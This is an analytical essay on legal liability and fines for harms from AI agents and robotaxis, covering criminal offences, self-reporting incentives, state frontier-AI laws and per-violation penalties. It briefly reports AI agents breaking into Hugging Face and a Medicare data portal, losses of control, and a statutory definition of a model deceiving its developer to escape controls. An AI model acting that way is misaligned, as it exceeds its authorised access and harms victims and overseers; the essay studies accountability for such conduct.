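A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI risk, makes a blunter proposal. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would make anyone who deploys an AI liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them, in both criminal and civil law. Where a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. Fault therefore still matters despite the title, but the AI's fault replaces the company's. Whoever runs the model would be liable. If Google ran Kimi, a model that another company developed, Google would be liable for its actions even though Google had not trained the model and might only be able to patch it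 or stop using it.

One commenter objected by comparing the developer to a dog owner. If his dog bites someone, he said, he should pay the medical bills, and perhaps more if it has bitten before, but treating him as if he had bitten the victim on purpose would be "frankly deranged." The proposer answered that an AI is far more like an employee than a dog. That drew another objection, that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one-off misconduct by a rank-and-file employee. State law usually doesn't allow it, the commenter said, and Justice Department guidelines discourage it at the federal level, so treating the AI as an employee would change very little. The proposer replied that prosecutors almost certainly would act if the misconduct became a pattern.

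The proposer's reply seems right for systems that share a policy, because by the tenth incident the conduct looks more like company practice than an employee's lapse. However, repetition doesn't answer the dog owner's objection. The owner of a dog that bites every postman has been careless, perhaps reckless, in failing to restrain it, but the bites don't show that the owner wanted anyone hurt.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

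Slabe would make that failure the crime, modelled on the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organization committed fraud, intending to benefit the organization. The organization is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

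The UK offence still requires a human to commit fraud, so Slabe proposes an offence based on harm instead. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. They would not have to prove what the AI knew or intended. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company could escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. American law already has something similar for banks. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case that centred on its failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

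How much the offence covers depends on its harm threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 illegal school-bus passes, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, there is about a 90% chance that nobody gets hurt. The offence would then not apply, even if the pattern of violations were obvious. If a billing agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $50 each, it does $500,000 of harm, but no single overcharge would meet a threshold of $100,000 per incident. Legislators would need to apply the threshold to the total harm from one fault. Even the Hugging Face break-in might fall short, since the known harm is largely the cost of cleaning up.

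The words "developed and deployed" also leave a gap, because a company that runs a model someone else trained has not developed it, and a developer that only licenses its model to others may not have deployed it.

Repetition helps the prosecution more under Slabe's proposal than under any of the others, because each new incident weakens the developer's defence. A developer may convince a court that it tested sensibly and could not have foreseen the first violation. After the twentieth, it has to explain why it was reasonable to rely on precautions that had already failed 19 times. The prosecution can make this argument without attributing a mental state to the AI system.

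The defence could also reward paperwork. Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to document every decision to lower a safeguard, since a written risk analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness, but that analysis may reflect good legal advice rather than real care. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal warned of the opposite problem, that companies liable only for negligence will avoid producing evidence of risks they might later have to explain. Slabe's reversed burden partly addresses this, because a developer that never looked for faults will struggle to prove due diligence.

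Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how the industry behaves. Convictions might be few because developers had prevented the harm, which would be good, or because courts accepted almost any compliance programme, in which case the offence would deter little.

### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider convicting the AI itself when no human is identifiably to blame for a harm. The usual objection is that a machine has no guilty mind. They answer that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, and that some crimes require no guilty mind. Punishing an AI might express society's condemnation and deter the people who build and use such systems, but they reject the idea because it would require radical legal change and could have significant drawbacks. They prefer modest changes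 to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted to convict models anyway. A convicted model would go to "jail", meaning that nobody could run it or closely related models for a set period, and its developer would have to show that it had become safer before it returned. The obvious advantage for a policy-level violation is that one order stops every copy. Proof would also be comparatively simple, because a court would need to know only what that version does and how often. Another participant pointed out that businesses that had built products on the model could find those products illegal overnight because someone else's strange prompt had triggered the violation.

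Putting a model in "jail" is in practice a ban on a product, which costs the developer sales. Calling it "punishment" adds little. OpenAI shut down its prototype without a conviction, and the shutdown did not change how it would train the next one. The model cannot change those training methods, but losing revenue gives the developer a reason to.

### What a conviction adds

A company can't go to prison, so a criminal fine and a civil penalty of the same size take the same amount of money from it. Two well-known articles from 1996 start from roughly this observation. In *Corporate Criminal Liability: What Purpose Does It Serve?*, Vikramaditya Khanna argued that civil liability could provide nearly everything useful in corporate criminal law at a lower cost. In *Corporate Crime*, Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes saw no good justification for corporate criminal liability. They warned that adding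 criminal fines to civil liability can push a company's total liability above the harm it caused and over-deter companies.

Criminal law's higher standard of proof strengthens their case. Suppose the state could prove 60% of violations to the civil standard but only 30% beyond reasonable doubt. For a company's expected penalty to equal $3 million of harm, a civil penalty would have to be $5 million and a criminal fine $10 million. Khanna also objected to relying on stigma. A fine moves money from the company to the public, whereas a ruined reputation harms the company without paying anybody, so it makes sense to use fines first.

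Slabe answers that damages only move money between two parties and don't mark the conduct as wrong. A conviction publicly condemns the conduct. It can also lead to an order withdrawing a model, or to probation, which requires the company to build and maintain a compliance programme under court supervision. Court-ordered reform suits policy-level violations especially well, but civil courts can order it too. The nonprofit suing OpenAI is seeking only such an order, and California is seeking one alongside its penalties. Waymo corrected its software under pressure from a civil regulator.

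Civil penalties don't have to be small either. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The legislature could raise the penalty per violation without creating a crime. Criminal investigators have stronger tools, such as search warrants, which could matter when the developer holds the logs. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. But legislators could also give civil agencies better access to logs.

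Khanna and Fischel and Sykes therefore seem to have the stronger argument on most policy-level violations. The case for a crime is strongest when people at the company know about a fault and leave the system running for longer than a safe repair takes. Those people have made a decision that the law can condemn, so a prosecutor doesn't need to find intent in software. If legislators made this an offence, *respondeat superior* would apply in the ordinary way, and every violation logged after the company learned of the fault would help to prove the charge. In England a senior manager would have to know about the fault, so the statute should also require engineers' reports of repeated violations to go to one.

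## Rewarding the company that finds and reports its own violations

A law against knowingly leaving a fault in a deployed system applies only to developers that know about the fault. Developers usually learn about faults by looking for them, and investigators can later use the findings against them. A heavy penalty can therefore discourage developers from looking for faults they would otherwise have found and fixed.

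Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed this problem for companies held liable under *respondeat superior*. Monitoring lowers such a company's expected fines because fewer employees break the law, but it also raises them because the authorities are more likely to punish the crimes that still happen. If the second effect is larger, a company that wants to keep its costs down will not monitor. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, points out that the same reasoning applies to civil damages for any wrong that outsiders can hardly detect without the company's help.

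### Whether to search the logs

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has illegally passed 6,000 stopped school buses and will pass another 4,000 before a scheduled software release happens to replace the faulty code. As before, each pass does $50 of expected harm. The developer could spend $60,000 to search its logs and find the fault now, which would prevent the remaining 4,000 passes and their $200,000 of expected harm.

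If the developer doesn't search, there is a 20% chance that outsiders discover the pattern, after which the logs prove every pass. If it does search, the chance rises to 50%, because engineers write up what they find, and an investigator can demand the document or an employee can leak it. (The proportions come from Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, where monitoring cuts five wrongs to three and raises the chance of detection from a fifth to a half.)

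Without the search, the developer expects to pay fines for 20% of 10,000 passes, or 2,000. With it, the developer expects to pay for half of 6,000, or 3,000. Because the search raises the expected number of fines, no fine amount can make it worthwhile. Searching leaves the developer $310,000 worse off at $250 per pass, which is the harm divided by the 20% chance of discovery, and $1.06 million worse off at $1,000 per pass.

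The result depends on how many violations are already in the logs. If the developer had searched after only 1,000 of the 10,000 passes, it would have expected to pay for 500 passes instead of 2,000. Ignoring its own cost, a search stops being profitable once 4,000 passes have occurred. A repair can end a policy-level violation but can't undo the passes on record, so a flat fine encourages developers to search early and deters those that have overlooked a fault for a long time, such as a year.

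Even when searching lowers the developer's expected bill, a flat fine may reward it too little. Suppose a search would prevent 6,000 of the 10,000 passes, saving society $300,000, and raise the chance of discovery only to a third. The matching fine is $150. The developer's expected bill falls from $300,000 to $200,000, so it will refuse any search that costs more than $100,000. Tripling the fine to $450 would correct that, but the developer would then expect to pay $150 for each remaining pass, three times the harm, and would run fewer cars than it should.

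### Two fines instead of one

Arlen and Kraakman separate measures that prevent violations from measures that bring them to light. For an AI developer, testing before release mostly belongs with prevention, while searching the logs of a system in service and reporting the results belong with what they call policing. (A test that leaves a written record of a fault does some of both.)

Strict liability works well for prevention. A developer knows better than any court which tests are likely to catch a fault, and it has good reason to choose them well if it expects to pay for all the harm. It also has reason to run only as many cars as are worth their full cost. But strict liability can fail to encourage policing, as the log search shows.

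Duty-based liability avoids that failure because a company that searches and reports properly owes nothing. In the example, the developer searches because a search costs $60,000 and the expected fines are $500,000. But the public still bears $300,000 of harm from the first 6,000 passes. If the fleet earned $200,000 over the period and did no other good to outsiders, the developer would make $140,000, but society as a whole would have a net loss of $160,000.

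Courts must also decide what counts as a proper search. Arlen and Kraakman think this is easier than it sounds, because a judge only has to ask whether some further measure would have prevented more harm than it cost, not design the ideal programme. An obvious candidate would be an automatic check for cars that move while a school bus's stop arm is out.

Their solution is a composite regime with two levels of fine. A company that has met all its duties still pays the harm divided by the chance that a violation comes to light when companies search and report. A company that has not met them pays a higher default fine. In the example a report makes discovery certain, so the lower fine is simply $50. The default can stay at $250:

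| What the developer does | Harm plus cost of search | Flat fine of $250 | Duty-based: $250, or nothing if duties are met | Composite: $250, or $50 if duties are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not search | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Searches, repairs, stays silent | $360,000 | $810,000 | $810,000 | $810,000 |
| Searches, repairs, reports | $360,000 | $1,560,000 | $60,000 | $360,000 |

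Under the composite regime, searching and reporting is the cheapest choice, and it costs the developer exactly what it costs society.

The reduction in the fine for self-reported violations has to be large. If the regulator halved the fine to $125 per reported pass, the developer's total would come to $810,000, and it would rather not search for violations. For searching to be worthwhile, the fine must fall to about $73, a cut of 71%. Only a cut to $50 would also lead the developer to choose the right fleet size.

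The fines must also give the developer a reason to report a fault once it has paid for the search and found one. This requires the default fine to be at least the reduced fine divided by the chance that the authorities find out anyway. If the reduced fine is $50 and that chance is 50%, a default fine of $100 is enough. If engineers could keep the secret nine times in ten, the default fine would have to be $500.

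Real searches miss some violations, so the lower fine should be slightly higher. If one search in ten misses the fault and outsiders discover a fifth of those missed faults, 92% of violations come to light and the fine should be about $54. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, only half of all violations come to light even with the best monitoring, so a company that did everything right still pays a fine of twice the harm.

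### Why reporting is the harder duty to enforce

Part of the case for a composite regime assumes that the violators are human employees. Monitoring deters employees only if they believe the company will actually monitor them. Under strict liability, a company has a reason to announce monitoring and then skip it, and its employees can work that out. Announcing an inspection doesn't stop software from repeating a fault it has learned. Searching for the fault helps by leading to a repair, so the developer gains nothing by pretending to search.

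That makes a simpler alternative more attractive for AI. A court could keep strict liability and adjust the fine to each company's actual chance of being caught. It would charge $250 per pass if the developer had not searched and $100 if it had, so the developer would expect to pay $50 per pass either way. Searching would then save it $140,000. By Arlen and Kraakman's count, a court must estimate two facts under this rule, the harm and the chance of detection, compared with eight under a composite regime. They prefer the simpler rule where employees' beliefs are not a problem.

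But it does little to encourage reporting. Once the developer has found the fault, it expects to pay $300,000 if it stays silent, because it faces a 50% chance of a $100 fine on each of 6,000 passes. If it reports, and the court lowers the fine to $50 because discovery is now certain, it also pays $300,000. Any embarrassment, lost business or private lawsuit from reporting will then make silence the better choice. The extra penalty is therefore needed mainly for AI developers that hide what they have found. Craswell worried about arguments in court over each company's multiplier, and two fixed fines would also avoid some of them.

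Another approach protects the company's records. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of legal privilege for environmental audits, which generally kept the reports out of court if the company promptly disclosed and corrected its violations. A privilege could work in the example, because if the search left the chance of discovery at 20%, the developer would expect to pay $360,000 with a search and $500,000 without one. But Arlen and Kraakman object that a privilege deprives the authorities of evidence against the individuals responsible, and that the fines must be very high because so few cases succeed. The loss of evidence would be worse for AI, since the developer's records may be the only proof of a pattern.

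### Evidence from sentencing and environmental law

The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, in force since 1991, are the best-known composite regime. A judge starts from a base fine, which often reflects the harm, and can multiply it by as much as four for a company that neglected its duties. An effective compliance programme and a prompt report can reduce the multiple to between 0.05 and 0.2. Judges usually order compensation for victims separately, so a company with the lowest multiple pays for the harm once, plus a fine of at most a fifth of that amount. This is enough to deter violations only if at least five in six are discovered. The discount is large enough to encourage companies to look for their own violations, but for violations that are hard to detect it comes close to forgiveness.

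The US Sentencing Commission reported in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received a reduction for an effective compliance programme. The incentive may still have worked, because prosecutors often decline to charge companies with good programmes, or settle with them through deferred prosecution agreements, and those companies never reach sentencing. The published formula therefore seldom determines what a well-run company pays.

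Krawiec, in *Organizational Misconduct* (2005), doubts that courts can tell a working compliance programme from a cosmetic one. If they can't, a company can get a reduced penalty by adopting an ethics code and a training course that its employees know nobody takes seriously. She points to several large studies in which organizations with more of the usual compliance structures also had more misconduct. This correlation has other possible explanations, since companies often adopt programmes after a scandal, and a good programme uncovers violations that would otherwise go unrecorded. Her remedy still makes sense despite this weakness in the evidence. She would reward companies for showing that their monitoring produced useful information and that they used it to penalize those responsible, rather than for simply having a programme. For a policy-level violation, the developer could show which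 search found the fault, when it did so, and what the repair changed.

In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. The agency waives the punitive part of the penalty but can still collect whatever the company saved by not complying. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared cases under this policy with those from the agency's ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and were more likely than the others to concern paperwork and less likely to concern emissions.

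The policy's design may explain some of this. A company that forgot to file a form saved almost nothing, so it pays almost nothing when it confesses. A company that put off buying pollution equipment may have to hand over several years of savings, which gives it a reason to stay silent. The equivalent among AI developers would be a company that reports its late documents but not its agents' violations.

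*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reached a more favourable result. Facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from them, which Toffel and Short thought the improvement justified. However, the facilities chose to come forward, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of company that volunteers. The two studies are compatible, because an offer of leniency can identify companies that are trying to comply and still bring in few of the violations that matter most.

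### What the three state AI laws punish

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

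A developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. The act sets no fine for the harm itself. If a model caused a billion-dollar disaster, a developer that had followed its framework and reported the incident on the fourteenth day would owe nothing under the act, though victims could still sue under other laws.

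The stated aim of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is "more transparency". The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The fines again apply to missing documents, misleading statements and unreported incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

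Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely follows the other two laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger matches California's, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* notes that the act gives injured people no right to sue.

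| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | 72 hours from learning of it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
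| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

All three laws penalize developers for failing to report an incident but leave liability for the harm itself to other laws. On their own they are duty-based, and the penalty for silence looks too small. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that the incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of silence is 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million. The fine would have to exceed $20 million for reporting to be cheaper. New York's original bill had maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

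Another weakness of the deadlines, which Arlen's argument would predict, is that a developer can avoid them by not looking for incidents. In each state, the clock starts only when the developer discovers, learns of or determines the incident. The framework partly makes up for this, because California can fine a developer that promises in its framework to review its agents' logs every week and doesn't. But the developer writes that promise itself, and an outsider would struggle to know whether it had kept it. Illinois's auditors could check, so the audit is probably more useful against policy-level violations than a somewhat larger fine would be.

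*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) predicts that developers will document their risks willingly, because good records reduce a responsible company's exposure to lawsuits. That is plausible under negligence law, where the records help to prove that the company took care. Under strict liability, care is no defence, and the same records mostly help the plaintiff. The paper also describes how the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An AI developer could similarly overlook its violations by not reading its logs.

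### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare breach

OpenAI has disclosed many incidents without a fine to force it. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). But disclosure can come late. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

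The right penalty for those three months depends on when OpenAI found out about the breach. If it knew in June, it broke the kind of duty that a reporting deadline enforces. If it learned of the breach only shortly before telling the government, it failed to search well enough for violations, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the delay.

California's law would probably not have helped in either case. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and catastrophic harm only on a scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model deceived its own developer to escape controls and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. According to the committee analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.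 Even if a breach were reportable, the report might not have reached the Australian government, because California lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as recipients, but not victims or foreign governments. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall outside the definition too.

Disclosure has become riskier for developers. California's lawsuit relies on what the state describes as OpenAI's own admissions, and Anthropic took a similar risk by searching its test records for break-ins. A developer watching both cases might reasonably decide to search less or publish less of what it finds.

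California should still penalize violations that a company reports, since the company owes for the harm, but it could charge less for them than for violations the state has to uncover itself. Suppose the legislature kept the present $2,500 penalty for incidents that a developer reported promptly and set $25,000 for those it concealed. If reporting brought no other costs, it would cost no more on average than silence as long as the state had at least a 10% chance of finding out. Because reporting can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers, the gap between the penalties would have to be wider.

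## Fines per violation: what is counted and what is capped

A penalty of $2,500 per incident can be trivial or serious, depending on what a court counts as an incident. If a court counted the Hugging Face break-in once, OpenAI would owe $2,500. If it counted each target (Hugging Face and the four accounts on other services), the total would be $12,500. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents, the total would be $1.75 million. The *unit of violation* is whatever the law counts as one violation, such as an act, a day, a vehicle, a victim, or a defect as a whole. The choice of unit hardly matters for a person who breaks a rule once or twice, but it can change the total for a policy-level violation by a factor of thousands.

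### One pattern, five ways of counting

Take again the fleet that illegally passes 10,000 stopped school buses and does $500,000 of expected harm. Suppose that 2,000 cars carry the fault for 100 school days, and that the authorities learn of every pass, so the fine needs no deterrence multiplier. A legislator can then pick an amount that brings the expected total to $500,000 under any unit. The differences appear when the company changes something:

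| Unit | Number | Fine per unit | Total if the company repairs the fault in half the time | Total if a partial repair halves the passes | Total if the fleet doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10,000 | $50 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Day | 100 | $5,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Vehicle | 2,000 | $250 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Injured child | 0.1 (expected) | $5 million | $250,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
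| Defect | 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| *Actual harm* | | | *$250,000* | *$250,000* | *$1 million* |

Only the fines per pass and per injured child rise with the harm in all three columns. The fine per injured child does so only on average, since the company has about a 90% chance of paying nothing and otherwise owes at least $5 million. A fine per vehicle gives the company no reason to fix the fault quickly, because the cars already have it. A fine per day does, but it doesn't increase if the company doubles the fleet. A fine per defect encourages careful testing before release but no precautions afterwards.

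Counting days is easier, though, because an investigator needs only the dates when the faulty version was released and repaired, not a complete log of passes.

### Parking tickets and California's notices

San Francisco fines Waymo for each parking violation, with no cap on the total. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, totaling $65,065. From January 2025 to mid-July 2026 it received 8,309, totaling $957,008, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The average fine rose only from about $110 to $115, so later tickets cost Waymo roughly as much as earlier ones.

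Waymo still received about 80 parking tickets a week in 2025 and 145 a week in 2026. Its Bay Area fleet grew by about half in a year, which probably explains a good part of the increase. At the 2026 rate, parking fines cost the company about $2 per car per day. That may be the right amount. A robotaxi that spends a minute in an empty tour-bus bay while a passenger gets out does little harm, and San Francisco may be content to allow such stops in exchange for a $115 fine each time.

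The concentration of tickets is harder to explain as good business. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that 577 of them were for one address near Pier 39, and that 2,038 were for spaces reserved for particular vehicles such as tour buses. At the average price, the Pier 39 address cost Waymo about $66,000, and marking one kerb as off-limits on the cars' map should cost far less. Either the spot is worth the money or nobody at Waymo had the job of reducing that bill. In Austin, where most of the tickets came from one repeated behavior, the entire bill since 2024 was $9,325, according to The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, which is probably too little for most companies to assign an engineer to the problem.

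California had no comparable charge for moving violations because its traffic code tied citations to a driver. A state law, AB 1777, filled part of the gap by letting police officers issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, starting 1 July 2026. These notices carry no fine, according to Wheelfront, although news reports often called them tickets.

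The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might hurt somebody. A manufacturer that doesn't can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Under the *California Code, Vehicle Code*, as published by FindLaw, the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute it. The DMV then investigates and decides whether the company must correct anything. If the company can't make the required corrections, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026).

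The only cost of another notice is therefore the added risk that the company will lose all or part of its permit. If a restriction would cost $20 million in fares, and another notice raised the chance of that restriction by 0.01 percentage points, the notice would cost $2,000, far more than a parking ticket. But neither the statute nor the DMV's memo specifies how many notices lead to a restriction, so a company can only guess how much each one adds to the risk. The DMV does impose restrictions. In November 2026, for example, it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

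### Cars: a charge per vehicle that stops at the 5,000th

Federal car-safety law counts violations by vehicle. A manufacturer breaks the law if, for example, it knows of a safety defect and fails to recall the cars, but the defect alone is not a violation. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per vehicle and $139,356,994 for a "related series" of violations, according to *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. At the maximum penalty per vehicle, the cap takes effect at the 5,000th vehicle.

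Rivers put Waymo's November 2026 recall at 4,488 vehicles. If Waymo had unlawfully failed to carry it out, the maximum penalty would have been about $125 million, below the cap of about $139 million, and each additional car would still have added $27,874. With the 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly wants, the last 15,000 would add nothing to the maximum, which would fall to just under $7,000 per car. For a manufacturer with a million faulty cars, it would be $139 per car. An AI service could reach such a cap much faster. If it handled a million conversations a day, broke the law in 1% of them and owed a penalty for each violation, it would reach the 5,000 violations needed to hit the cap in half a day.

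In 2014 General Motors agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum for a related series of violations, for reporting a faulty ignition switch late. It had recalled about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The penalty came to about $13 a car. Without the cap, the maximum of $7,000 a car would have totaled about $18 billion. Congress tripled the maximum per vehicle to $21,000 in a law of December 2015, as the Federal Register (2016) records. But it also tripled the cap, to $105 million, so cars beyond the first 5,000 still did not increase the maximum fine.

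A manufacturer can owe more than the cap if its violations belong to several series. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler accepted a $105 million penalty, three times the cap then, in a settlement that covered 23 recalls. An AI developer would therefore argue that all the faults in its software are related, while a regulator would want to start a new series for each fault, or even for each release that still contained it. It would make sense to start a new series when a repair fails, because the company would then have a new reason to check its work.

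The same regulation has a cap that avoids the problem. For fuel-consumption violations by heavier vehicles, the maximum for a series is $51,668 multiplied by the number of vehicles or engines the manufacturer produced in the relevant class, so each additional vehicle raises the maximum. However, the regulation penalizes false information less than withheld information. A manufacturer that refuses to hand over information can owe $27,874 a day, and a single refusal would take almost 14 years to reach the cap. One that knowingly submits false information after certifying it can owe only $6,823 a day under the provision for false reports, and that penalty stops growing after 200 days. Criminal law may add penalties for lying, but a regulator that depends on a developer's logs should set fines for falsifying them at least as high as fines for withholding them.

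### Fingerprints: from every scan to every person

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without written consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. White Castle had employees scan a finger to see their pay stubs and use its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that every scan without consent was a separate violation.

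White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion for up to 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million each. The majority replied that trial courts could award less and suggested that the legislature clarify the law. The legislature did so in August 2024, and repeated scans of the same person by the same method now count as one violation. At $1,000 per person, damages for 9,500 employees would be $9.5 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

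Counting people fits the harm better here than counting scans, because a company that already holds someone's fingerprint does them little more harm by scanning it again. But the company then pays the same for one day of unlawful scanning as for ten years. Once it has scanned every employee, the damages give it no reason to stop, although each new hire still costs it $1,000.

Repeated violations should be counted separately when each one does new harm. If a shop's face-recognition system mistakes the same customer for a thief on every visit, the tenth accusation hurts her about as much as the first. A law that counted violations per customer would fine the developer for only one of the ten.

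### Books: $1.5 billion for about 480,000 works

Under American copyright law, an owner can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These limits stay the same no matter how many copies the infringer made.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training its models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The company settled with the authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It covers about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. Statutory damages for that many works would have been at least $360 million, and could have reached $72 billion if the infringement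 was wilful. Many of the seven million copies were duplicates or lacked the timely US registration that the settlement required, so Anthropic paid nothing for them.

Anthropic agreed to pay $3,000 for any eligible book beyond the first 500,000, but another copy of the same book would have added nothing to statutory damages. Counting works rather than copies suits a pirate library fairly well, because a second copy does the author little harm. It works badly for a model that prints the same song lyrics for a million users, because all those copies infringe only one song. The songwriter can claim actual losses and the developer's profits instead, but would have to prove them.

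### The EU's cap on turnover

The EU's AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, the cap is €35 million or 7%. For most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures.

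These fines were introduced in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and national authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, although models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

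A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million under the 3% limit, whether its system had broken the rules a thousand times or a billion. Below the limit, the authorities are supposed to consider how long the breach lasted and how many people it affected, so another violation may well raise the fine, though nobody can say by how much. Once the fine reaches the limit, another violation adds nothing to it, although any extra revenue that comes with the violation raises the limit by three cents per euro.

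Because the EU's cap depends on turnover, its fines can hurt a very large company, while fines capped at $139 million cannot. But turnover is a poor measure of harm, since a developer whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising has a far higher cap than an independent developer with the same model and the same violations.

### What the US Constitution allows

If legislators remove a cap, the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution still prohibits "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a penalty is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. The defendant had tried to take $357,144 in cash out of the country without reporting it, and the Court did not let the government keep all of it, because he had caused little harm.

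An AI developer could have a good constitutional challenge to a fine if the legislature set it for one method of detection and prosecutors then used another. If cars illegally pass school buses 10,000 times, causing $500,000 of harm, and police ticket only 1% of the violations, a $5,000 fine makes the total equal to the harm. If the logs later prove all 10,000 violations, the same fine totals $50 million. A lower fine for violations proved from the logs would avoid the challenge.

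When a machine repeats a violation, an ordinary penalty can quickly add up to an unconstitutional total. Automated telephone calls have already raised this problem. American law lets people collect $500 for each unlawful robocall, and in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million of them, for a total of $925 million. In 2022 a federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider whether the total was so large that it violated due process, even though $500 for one call was lawful.

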